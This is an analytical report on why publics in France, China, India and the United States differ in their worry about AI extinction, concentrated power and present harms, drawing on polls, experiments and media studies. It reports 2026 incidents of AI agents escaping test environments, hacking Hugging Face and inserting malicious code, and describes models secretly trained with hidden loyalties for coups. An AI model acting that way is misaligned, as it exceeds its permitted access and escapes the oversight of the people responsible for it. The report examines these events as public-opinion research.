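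Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 79% accepted extinction as a reason not to develop superhuman AI and 75% accepted concentrated power. Among low scorers, both figures were 48%. This is weak evidence for the expertise explanation, because people earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Those who follow warnings about AI would score higher. The result also depends on how one measures knowledge, since people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were unusually likely to support unrestricted development (46%).

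### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of corporate power have argued that warnings of extinction help AI companies, because people thinking about a future superintelligence may pay less attention to biased software, lost privacy and false information today. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, for example, called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI.

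Swoboda and colleagues turned this complaint into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues examine whether it is real, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would lead to distraction.

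Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but it is doubtful that warnings of catastrophe caused the increase. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. Still, the warnings may have added to the hype, because telling investors that a product might end the world implies that it is extremely powerful.

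Executives have a prominent place in AI policy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that rich industries usually do, and that tobacco and energy companies gained their influence by playing down dangers. It is hard to blame the weakness of the White House accord on people taking extinction too seriously. Critics can point out that companies agreed to police themselves after weeks of extinction warnings, but the president who signed the accord rejected those warnings, and Amodei, who had given one, wanted independent evaluators inside the companies.

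The paper has less evidence on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. It mentions only that Google's chief executive called inaccurate and biased images from the company's AI "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. It argues more convincingly that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

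On legislation, the paper's example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed several on deepfakes. The example is less useful now because Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risk in September 2025. He also signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks later, so it still seems possible to legislate on both kinds of risk.

The second premise assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues think this is often false, though they accept some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased and abusive text out of training data might reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in this conclusion. They also ask the critics to prove causation, which hardly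 anyone in a policy debate can do, so "unproven" would be fairer than "false".

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that directly test part of the argument. The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different risks. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

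Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people forget about discrimination or false information.

The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the month to superintelligence can't also use it to examine hiring software. Newspapers' front pages and foundations' budgets are limited in the same way. The experiments also showed people only a few headlines, while the critics fear the effect of years of coverage. The midterms offer some evidence about a longer period, since extinction was widely covered in September and the campaign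 was still about electricity bills and data centres in November.

### When concentrated power is the catastrophe

Some researchers think the argument about distraction wrongly separates the two worries, because AI could cause a catastrophe by concentrating power, for example through a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone seizing a country has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can stay at home. If AI could do the work of both, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

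The paper describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve that person, and the hidden loyalty could spread when the model helps to build later ones, including those an army buys. A small group could keep to itself the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design. In all three cases, the AI would still be under someone's control, but almost everyone else would have lost control permanently.

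People could also lose power without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Most American federal revenue, for example, comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls, so a government that impoverished its workers would soon run out of money. If AI companies did most of the work and paid most of the taxes, the government could neglect its citizens and lose little revenue.

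The paper makes a similar argument about culture, because AI could write and recommend more and more of it. Each loss would make the others harder to reverse. Voters might want to tax the owners of AI, but the owners would have more money to spend on politics, and AI would produce much of what voters read about the tax. Nobody would have to intend this result, and every step could look sensible. A company that refused to replace its staff would lose customers to one that did, and a country that refused might fall behind its rivals.

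One objection is that people don't owe all their influence to being useful. Politicians compete hard for the votes of retired people, who do little paid work, and Norway is still democratic even though its government gets a great deal of money from oil. But neither example shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone, because retired people live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil.

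Another objection is that capable AI could help ordinary people defend themselves. If everyone had an AI adviser that understood tax law and read every bill, citizens might notice a loss of influence sooner than they do now. This depends on the advisers serving the interests of their users rather than those of the companies that supply them. Even then, citizens might notice the loss but be unable to stop it.

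There are good practical reasons to think that an AI coup isn't imminent. Several companies have systems of similar ability, so no single group has exclusive access, and today's AI can't patrol a city. American voters still have considerable power over the industry, since its preferred candidates did badly in November despite the money behind them. These reasons would weaken if one developer pulled far ahead or armies automated most of their work.

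Critics of corporate power may also dislike having their complaint turned into one about existential risk. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software has already lost some control over her life, and she shouldn't have to show that humanity's future is at stake before anyone listens. Researchers who think in terms of catastrophe may treat her case only as an early sign of something worse.

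Even people who accept both worries may disagree about what to do. The safest way to prevent loss of control might be to let only a few closely watched companies build the most advanced AI, but that would make those companies extremely powerful. Letting everyone download the best models would spread that power, but some of it would go to people who want to build weapons. Some measures avoid this conflict. For example, an auditor could check a model for both hidden loyalties and attempts to avoid being shut down, provided that neither the company nor the president could fire the auditor for finding something.

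## Does closeness to the most advanced AI explain the differences?

Closeness to frontier AI seems to explain who warns about it first better than which countries' publics worry. Most of the people who called for a slowdown in the summer of 2026 worked for the American companies that build the most advanced systems. But in September, adults in France and Canada, which have no company at that level, were about as likely as Americans to see at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

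The exposure explanation is hard to test because a country can be close to AI in several ways. It may host frontier developers, have a capable model of its own, use AI heavily or suffer when an AI system misbehaves. Countries that rank high on one of these measures often rank low on another.

### Four ways of being close

The United States has OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and several Chinese companies are near the frontier. The European Union has almost no frontier developers, and Digi24 calls France's Mistral the most credible European competitor. India's government chose four start-ups to build foundation models.

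It is harder to say how far behind the other countries' models are. In the simulated cyberattack that BOOM described to its Indian readers, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed about 60% as many steps as the leading American models on average. The real gap in skill could be larger, because later steps of an attack may be harder than early ones. A model that is behind at hacking may also be level at something else. For France there is only Arthur Mensch's claim that Mistral's models match Anthropic's Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, which is weaker evidence than a score on a shared test.

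France is ahead of the United States in AI use. My Republica, a Nepali news site, reports Microsoft estimates that put France among the five countries that use AI most and the United States 21st, at 31.3%. China's figure was 16.4%. But Microsoft relied mainly on computers running Windows and on its own products, and it lacked consolidated data for China, so its estimate may miss people there who use Chinese chatbots on their phones.

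China looks very different in surveys of workers and consumers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than 80% of employees in China and India use AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026), based on a survey of 40,000 consumers, ranks India first for engagement with AI, with Ecuador and China close behind.

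These Indian figures probably describe a minority of Indians, because a survey of employees reaches an office worker in Bangalore much more easily than a farm labourer in Bihar. Futurism reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, only 14% of Indian adults had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with about half of French adults.

The best-known victim of an AI incident is Hugging Face, a French-American company. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) counts the attack on it by OpenAI's agents among the events behind the new debate about AI risk. But hardly any French or American adults can have felt the attack's effects themselves.

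The table compares these measures with two levels of concern from earlier polls. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Measure | France | China | India | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Mistral, behind the leaders | several near the frontier | start-ups building foundation models | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Digi24; Grey and Segerie; *India AI Governance Guidelines* |
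| Steps completed in a 32-step simulated cyberattack | – | 17 (Kimi K3) | – | 28.5 (average of leading models) | BOOM |
| Use of AI, Microsoft's estimate | among the top five countries | 16.4% (incomplete data) | – | 31.3% | My Republica |
| Employees who use AI at work | – | over 80% | over 80% | – | Stanford HAI |
| Link to the Hugging Face attack | victim is part French | – | – | victim is part American; agents were OpenAI's | Sacchi and Buzzelli |
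| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, September 2026 | 62.3% | – | – | 63% | Clubic; Common Dreams |
| Dangers of AI "very serious", Gen Z only, 2025 | 18% | 13% | 40% | 40% | GlobeScan |

### Do the closest countries worry most?

Americans did not stand out in the September poll, which suggests that hosting frontier developers does not make people much more afraid of catastrophe. In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, according to Irtafax, a narrow range for a group that includes both the United States and Spain. Hosting may still add a few points, since more Americans than French thought destruction almost certain.

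Americans differ more from Europeans on the harm AI does now. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that 50% of Americans say AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Britain's figure of 46% weakens the exposure explanation, because Britain is much closer to the United States in its answers than in the size of its AI industry. The two countries share a language and a lot of news, which could explain the similarity at least as well.

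The evidence from China counts against the exposure explanation but doesn't refute it. China's AI companies are second only to America's and its employees use AI heavily, but young Chinese people were the least likely of the four groups to call AI's dangers very serious. Most students surveyed at two of Beijing's best universities didn't think AI could threaten the human race, though they are closer to the country's leading laboratories than almost anyone their age. However, they answered in April 2024, when Chinese models were less capable, and nobody has asked a sample of Chinese adults the September 2026 question.

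India is also hard to explain by closeness, for the opposite reason. It is furthest from the frontier, but its young people were as likely as young Americans to call the dangers very serious. Stanford HAI also reports that nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, the most of any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only two. Heavy use at work might explain the rise, because an accountant who sees software do half her job has a new reason to be nervous. But Chinese employees use AI just as much, and China seems to have remained calm.

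Closeness to the most advanced AI explains the differences between official documents somewhat better. The Chinese standards committee wrote in 2024 that AI might try to seize control from humans. The French commission called an existential threat hypothetical that same year, and the Indian guidelines described loss of control as a danger to public order in 2025. Of these three countries, China is nearest the frontier and used the strongest language. But the United States is nearer still, and its president called the danger a hoax.

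Four countries are too few to settle whether exposure explains worry. They can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a ranking by exposure and an unrelated ranking by worry would match perfectly about once in 24 attempts. With four measures of exposure and two of worry, there are eight pairs of rankings to compare. If we treat the pairs as independent, the chance that at least one matches perfectly by luck is about 29%, so the best match among the eight would be weak evidence of a link.

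The four countries also differ in income, language, censorship and trust in government, and any of these could hide an effect of closeness to the most advanced AI or be mistaken for one. A better test would be to ask the same questions in thirty or forty countries, or to compare people within one country who live and work at different distances from the developers.

Comparisons within countries are mixed. Americans who use AI daily were less worried than occasional users, and in two surveys AI researchers in industry seemed no more worried about catastrophe than those in universities. Neither result suggests that working with AI every day generally makes people fear it.

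California is a possible exception. Digi24 reports that voters there are losing trust in AI as politicians tighten the rules. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster work on new oversight standards and asked state agencies to study whether the most advanced models need a compulsory off switch. But leaders of both parties in other states have also promoted stricter controls, so it isn't clear that living near the companies is the reason.

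### What changed over the summer of 2026

Closeness might still explain changes over time, even if it doesn't explain differences between countries, because the incidents of 2026 brought the danger closer to everyone. That summer, AI agents that were supposed to stay inside controlled tests accessed outside systems without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, and at first neither company knew.

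Warnings from inside the industry followed. Clubic reports that more than 1,200 employees of the large American AI laboratories signed a letter at the end of July asking for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he warned that agents, and eventually models that improve themselves, could escape meaningful human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI then supported Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace.

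Only a poll that repeats the same question can show whether these events changed people's minds. Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans since March 2026 what effect AI is having on society. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* reports that 39% called the effect negative in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August. This was the highest figure so far, but opinion may not have changed since August. The September poll had a sample of 1,277, and if the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is nearly four points.

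The small change is surprising because 69% of respondents had followed the news about companies calling for slower development. Americans may already have made up their minds about AI. Another 2026 Ipsos survey, described in *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, found 35% negative and 10% positive, close to the 39% and 11% in September.

However, the Reuters question is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe, because someone can start to fear extinction without changing their opinion of what AI is doing to society today. YouGov's 2025 question about extinction was too different from Public First's to serve as a baseline. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the September headlines probably did raise fear of catastrophe, at least for a time.

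Much of the worry predates the incidents. Losing human control over AI was already one of the most common fears in Public First's 15-country survey, which GZERO Media (2026) reported on 22 June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late 2025, a South African whom Gallup interviewed to test its questions said of AI, "This thing is gonna kill us." Lau and Nugroho report that he thought so because AI knows how people think and therefore knows their weaknesses. He also proudly called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee.

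People also wanted regulation before the incidents. Sacchi and Buzzelli surveyed 11 countries in spring 2024 and found that majorities in all of them supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. South Korea has a far larger technology industry than Italy but similar support, so a large technology industry doesn't seem to make people much keener on regulation.

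Respondents' views on AI at work depended heavily on who would gain from it. They wanted the strictest rules when job losses brought companies no extra profit, and were much more relaxed when AI created new jobs alongside the losses. These views had little to do with machines escaping control, which is a reason not to read every demand for regulation in 2026 as a reaction to the summer's news.

For France, the only repeated question comes from Pew Research Center, which found no overall rise in concern between 2025 and 2026. Its 2025 interviews outside the United States ran from 8 January to 26 April. If the 2026 interviews took place in the same months, both rounds came before the incidents and can't show their effect.

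Another French figure suggests that opinion there was still unsettled before September. In the survey that Dessewffy describes, published in August, 41% to 45% of people in France and four other European countries gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. A few weeks later, more than six in ten French adults saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The September warnings may have persuaded some of the undecided, or those people may already have feared catastrophe while being unsure whether AI is useful. We can't tell which without earlier answers to the question about risk.

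### How far the news travelled

Within days, the alarm had reached Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who backed a slower pace in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September. Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her saying that "after the HuggingFace incident, developers are ringing the alarm". She argued that if the people who build the technology are clear about the danger, politicians should be too.

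Her speech can't explain why so many French people in the September poll saw a danger, because Public First finished its interviews the day before she gave it. Respondents could base their answers on the incidents, the industry's warnings and Trump's dismissal.

Von der Leyen's support was also more cautious than the headlines suggested. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she based her case on hacking and responded with partnerships and a meeting with the leading AI companies. She cited agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code. But her main fear was that powerful hacking tools would soon belong to "adversaries who see the world very differently from us", which is a worry about foreign power as well as catastrophe. She also wanted Europe to have more computing power and AI capabilities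 of its own.

Von der Leyen may have found it easier to support a slowdown because Europe was further from the frontier and had less to lose, which makes her support doubtful evidence for the exposure explanation. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) notes that in 2025 European AI had been "essential to Europe's future independence". A year later she said that Europe didn't need to develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it. But Digi24 reports that the warnings put many European officials in a difficult position after a year spent trying to catch up in the AI race.

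Mistral, a French company with a great deal to lose, rejected the slowdown, and France's finance minister shared its suspicion of American motives. The French press covered both the warnings and the reply, so French people heard the case for alarm and the case against it at about the same time.

In China the effects are clearest in diplomacy, especially in the channel that Beijing and Washington agreed to set up for AI incidents. Chinese officials had written about loss of control long before the summer, so the incidents probably made an existing concern more urgent. It is unclear how much the Chinese public heard about them, because no known survey in China has asked, as Reuters did, who had followed the news.

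Indian readers could follow the story in English on the day it happened. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) is a Reuters report on von der Leyen's speech that also describes Coxon's resignation and Amodei's appeal. But the newspaper notes that the text came automatically from a syndicated feed, so its publication is weak evidence of what Indian editors thought important. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) came from a Turkish news agency. Both articles presented the alarm as something happening to Americans and Europeans.

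Reports like these reach few of the Indians who have barely heard of AI. BOOM's newsletter on Kimi K3 at least gave Indian readers a more local reason to care.

Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, contrasts Washington's talk of doom with the optimism Gallup found across much of the world. In 25 of the 37 countries polled, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Gallup probably did many of its interviews before September, so the results don't show that people heard the warnings and dismissed them.

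### Capability or warnings?

Few people can observe for themselves how capable the most advanced AI is. In Gallup's trial interviews, Lau and Nugroho found that people generally took AI to mean chatbots and often left out other systems. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter to their landlord can't tell from this that a related system could break into a company's servers. They learn that from the news, and journalists get much of this information from the developers.

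The public may respond mostly to warnings. Digi24 describes a panic that began in Silicon Valley and spread to other Western countries. If that is right, being close to a laboratory matters less than hearing and believing its warnings. Similar French and American answers would then be unsurprising, because both publics heard the same warnings from the same people.

The effects of the warnings and the incidents are hard to separate, though. Amodei, Coxon and von der Leyen all spoke after AI agents had broken into real systems, and their words might have had little effect without those break-ins. A survey experiment could help. One group would read about the Hugging Face attack without any AI company's comment, another would read an executive's warning that mentions no incident, and a third would read neither. If the first group became more worried than the second, that would suggest people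 respond more to what AI does than to what executives say about it. Running the experiment in India as well as in France and the United States would show whether people far from the most advanced AI react differently to the same facts.

Some people in the industry think the warnings are partly advertising. When asked about the summer's hacking incidents, Max Junestrand, chief executive of the Swedish-American AI company Legora, said he thought a lot of it was marketing that exaggerated what the systems could do, according to Digi24. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, also accused people raising the alarm of exaggerating. Only about a quarter of French adults shared this suspicion in the September poll.

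The suspicion is more convincing for some warnings than for others. If a company admits to an attack on another company, the victim can check what happened, and the admission invites lawsuits and regulation. Coxon gave up his job. An estimate of the chance of disaster is much easier to exaggerate because nobody can check it. For example, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. The people who play down the danger also have commercial motives. Huang's company sells chips to developers, who would buy fewer of them in a slowdown.

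Closeness to the most advanced AI poorly explains why these four publics differ. Hosting frontier companies, having strong models and using AI heavily all fail to predict who worries, and the incidents made no clear difference to answers to the one American question that pollsters repeated. Closeness better explains where the alarm came from, since the people who demanded a slowdown in July worked in the laboratories. But their 1,200 signatures don't show what most of their colleagues think.

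This conclusion could change if a new poll found that Chinese adults answered the question about AI destroying humanity as the French and Americans did. China would then no longer be a counterexample, but India and the narrow range among Western countries would still be hard to explain.

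## Do history, trust, media and funding explain the differences?

History and institutions explain fairly well why officials, courts and campaigners in the four countries stress different AI risks, but they explain much less about what ordinary people fear. French and American adults hardly differ in how much they fear an AI catastrophe, and few studies have traced an influence from its source to people's opinions.

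The emphasis explanation covers several possible causes that people often lump together as "culture". A past scandal may have left behind a regulator that still looks for similar abuses. People may fear whichever government they trust least. Newspapers may cover some dangers more than others, and donors may pay only some experts to speak. Each of these could be true without the others.

### Scandals that left institutions behind

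French worry about surveillance can be traced to a scandal in 1974, when the newspaper Le Monde revealed a government plan, known as SAFARI, to link official files on everyone in France through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law in 1978, which created the CNIL, the authority that inspected the cameras in Nice 45 years later.

The United States had a similar scandal at the same time, Watergate. Congress then passed the Privacy Act of 1974 but set up no permanent authority to enforce it. France therefore has officials whose whole job is to check whether a system like the one in Nice is lawful, and the United States has no national equivalent. Having this institution probably matters more than remembering the scandal, since few French people under 60 can remember SAFARI.

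French worry about dependence is even older. In the 1960s the American government blocked exports of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme, and the American company General Electric took control of Bull, the leading French computer maker. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with a plan to build a national computer industry. The industry never caught up with its American rivals, but the research institute founded under the plan, now called Inria, later helped run the research part of France's AI strategy.

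K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired Indian judge, challenged the Aadhaar identity scheme in court in 2012. His case led to the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling on privacy, which set the main legal test that opponents of police facial recognition use.

These examples are persuasive partly because they all end in a present-day worry. Germany is a useful check. Two dictatorships there kept files on their citizens within living memory, yet 70% of Germans trust their country to regulate AI, one of the highest shares in Europe. A history of state surveillance can evidently leave people with both strong privacy laws and confidence in the government that applies them.

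### National visions of AI

Scholars use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a society's shared picture of the future it wants from technology, when institutions act on that picture. For example, a government that pictures AI mainly as a doctor's assistant will pay hospitals to organise their data. Companies will then build products for hospitals, and officials will have promises to keep. After a few years, it will be hard to change to a different plan for AI.

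Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, looked for such visions in 14 strategy documents and speeches from China, France, Germany and the United States between 2017 and 2021. They found that all four governments said much the same thing: AI was inevitable, the country had to adopt it or fall behind, and the uncertainty called for strong leadership.

But the four governments wanted AI for different purposes. China's 2017 development plan presented AI as a tool for keeping order that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". A government that wants AI for this purpose is unlikely to call it a danger, and China's 2024 safety framework didn't list it as one. In a 2018 speech, President Macron warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control. The first Trump administration wanted to remove barriers to American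 industry.

The dates are at least consistent with an influence, since China's plan came seven years before the framework.

But these documents are weak evidence that national visions cause national worries. If we infer a French vision from French strategy papers and then use it to explain why those papers stress sovereignty, our reasoning is circular. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, makes the related point that strategies show what institutions want, but we need further evidence to know what happens in workplaces or whether the public can challenge a decision.

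Bareis and Katzenbach's method also depends on interpretation, because they read the documents closely for recurring themes instead of counting how often each risk appeared. Another reader might have picked out different passages. Their study didn't include India.

A country may not have a single vision of AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act, in which interest groups presented concerns about AI in different and often conflicting ways. In France, a police supplier and La Quadrature du Net disagree about cameras despite sharing a national history.

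### Whom people trust to regulate AI

If trust explains the differences, people should worry most about the powers they trust least. In 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the share who had at least some trust in each. Pew didn't survey people in China.

| Respondents | Own country | EU | United States | China |
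|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% (own country) | 13% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

The French figures fit the French debate about sovereignty. Trust in the United States was lower in France than in any other country surveyed, and it was low on both the left (16%) and the right (27%). The French trusted China even less, yet French officials complain more about American companies, presumably because France uses more American technology. Distrust may therefore become a political issue only when a country also depends on the one it distrusts.

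People in France and the United States have similar levels of trust in their own country to regulate AI. In France, 45% had little or no trust, compared with 47% in the United States. If the French argue more about police cameras than Americans do, there must be another reason, perhaps that French critics can take complaints to a regulator and the courts.

Public opinion doesn't seem to explain the main concerns of India's government or its critics. The government worries about depending on a few foreign companies, most of them American, but Indians had more trust in the United States to regulate AI than Americans did. Its critics in digital rights groups worry about India's police and welfare departments, but 71% of Indians had a lot of trust in their country's ability to regulate AI. Indian opinion of the United States may have changed since Anthropic withdrew its best models in June 2026.

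Fewer than half of Indian respondents had heard even a little about AI. Those who said they trust the government to handle it were, in many cases, probably not thinking about AI, and may have meant only that they trust the government in general.

Across Pew's 25 countries, people tend to be less worried about AI where they trust their government more. The correlation between trust in their own country's regulation and the share of people more concerned than excited about AI is about −0.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse match and 0 no match. Trust would then account for roughly a quarter of the variation in concern. Australia and Japan are clear exceptions. In Australia, 65% trust their country's regulation, yet 49% are mainly concerned about AI. In Japan, only 41% trust it, but just 28% are mainly concerned.

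This correlation doesn't show that distrust causes worry. In France, 63% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 35% of those who were mainly concerned. People who expect AI to go well may find it easier to trust the government to regulate it, and people who are satisfied with life in general may worry less about both AI and its regulation. Pew also measured concern without asking what people were concerned about, so its results can't show whether distrust leads to worry about concentrated power or about catastrophe.

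Trust can also shift when the government changes, even though the country's history stays the same. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. If a Democrat won the next presidential election, the American figures might well reverse.

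Another 2025 survey also suggests that Americans are unusually distrustful. Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of them trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey, compared with a worldwide average of 54%. This may be one reason so many Americans look to private companies and campaigners more than to a federal agency for protection from AI, but neither survey included a question about that.

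### What newspapers cover

In the largest comparison available, American newspapers did not write more about extinction than European ones, contrary to what we would expect if the media explained the differences. We would also expect French newspapers to write more about surveillance and monopoly, but the comparison can't be used to test that.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. The AI model GPT-4o identified the harms in each article and sorted them into categories. Of these articles, 16,312 from 27 countries mentioned at least one harm. About half (50.6%) covered risks to society, such as job losses and election misinformation, and a third covered legal and rights-related risks. Only 7.2% covered existential risk.

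Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of articles in Europe and 6.7% in North America. An outlet's politics seemed to matter about as much as its region, since the share was 9.1% for right-leaning outlets and 6.8% for left-leaning ones. Neither gap is large, and the order of the main risks was similar almost everywhere. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared ideas of what makes a good story, or the technology industry's influence on coverage, may make English-language journalism similar worldwide.

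"Europe" in this study mostly means Britain. Before sorting, about 68% of the downloaded European articles came from Britain and 3% from France. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit during the period, which probably increased British coverage of extinction. Only 549 of the nearly 43,000 articles downloaded worldwide came from China, and those were all in English and therefore written largely for foreigners. Almost 5,000 came from India, but Hindi or Tamil newspapers may cover AI quite differently from the English-language press, whose readers tend to be richer and live in cities.

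The study also can't compare worry about catastrophe with worry about power in each country, because GPT-4o was bad at recognising worry about power. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand to check the model. It found about 36 of the 38 harms they put under existential risk, but only about six of the 22 they put under "structure and power". Allaham and colleagues therefore left that category out of their regional results. Worries about power were probably harder to spot, as in open survey answers, because people describe them in so many different words.

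The hand-sorted sample gives a rough idea of what the full results might have shown. The researchers put 15 harms under authoritarian use of AI, which is classed in the regional results as a risk to society. Together with the 22 under "structure and power", that makes 37 harms about power, compared with 38 about existential risk. Another 72 were about privacy, and some of those would also count as worries about power. The sample is too small to divide by country, but it suggests that the English-language press wrote about power at least as often as existential risk.

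Even the figures for existential risk are less precise than they look. In the test sample, about a quarter of the harms that GPT-4o labelled existential belonged in other categories. The published instructions to the model also define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because somebody copied the definition from another category. The model still found nearly all the right examples, so it must have relied on the label rather than the definition. But a difference of 2.3 percentage points between continents could partly reflect labelling errors.

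A better study would use newspapers in French, Mandarin, Hindi and English from the same months, with native speakers sorting the articles about power. Research on Chinese-language coverage has begun. Bareis and Katzenbach cite a 2020 study by Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, which found that private companies dominated positive talk about AI in China, much as they do in Western countries, while the government promoted it more strongly.

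Even a good study of coverage wouldn't show that newspapers cause their readers' worries, because editors also print what they think readers already care about. Language is one clue that news matters. In the nine-country survey that Social Europe describes, as many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while their counterparts in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. Shared political values evidently don't lead voters in different countries to the same view of AI, but a shared language and supply of news might. Tibor Dessewffy, who wrote the article, prefers other explanations, including data centres. He reports that 63% of Americans would see one next door as bad news, at least twice the share in the European countries. The survey didn't test whether news or data centres explain the difference.

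### Which warnings move people?

Experiments can separate cause from correlation better than surveys can. Hoes and Gilardi showed Americans and Britons headlines that made them more worried about catastrophe, so coverage can influence fear. Whether that fear leads people to act is a separate question.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three warnings covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four warnings and chose the most and least compelling. A warning chosen equally often as most and least compelling would score about zero.

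Warnings about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Warnings about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. They came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes overwhelming, and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. The test didn't check any of these. If the reasons are right, they should apply in France and India as much as in the United States, so they can't explain why countries differ.

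The result is weak evidence about worry over concentrated power, because none of the themes was surveillance, monopoly or foreign control. Inequality was the closest theme, and it also did poorly, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it more than to any other. A warning about a named company reading people's messages might have done much better than a general one about inequality.

The method only ranks warnings against one another, so the one that comes last may still persuade many people. Each theme has just three warnings, so a single badly written one can lower the average. A warning about an AI therapist, for example, did so badly that it pulled the mental health theme well below zero. Respondents chose what they found compelling, but nobody checked whether they later acted on their views, such as by signing a petition or calling a senator.

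The researchers are campaigners who want the public to press for AI regulation. They take existential risk seriously, so they did not want to show that the danger is unreal. But some of them had already recommended campaigning on jobs and relationships after a survey that June, and the new result supported that advice.

The test also took place before AI agents broke out of controlled tests in 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a 1983 film about nuclear war, *The Day After*, succeeded because many people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a warning about losing control of AI might work better now that it can mention a real attack on a company. Testing the same 18 warnings again would show whether it does.

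### Who pays for the experts

In the message test, extinction was the least persuasive theme with the public, yet it became a regular subject in American politics. Public demand probably didn't put it there, and organisations with money, staff and contacts are a more likely cause.

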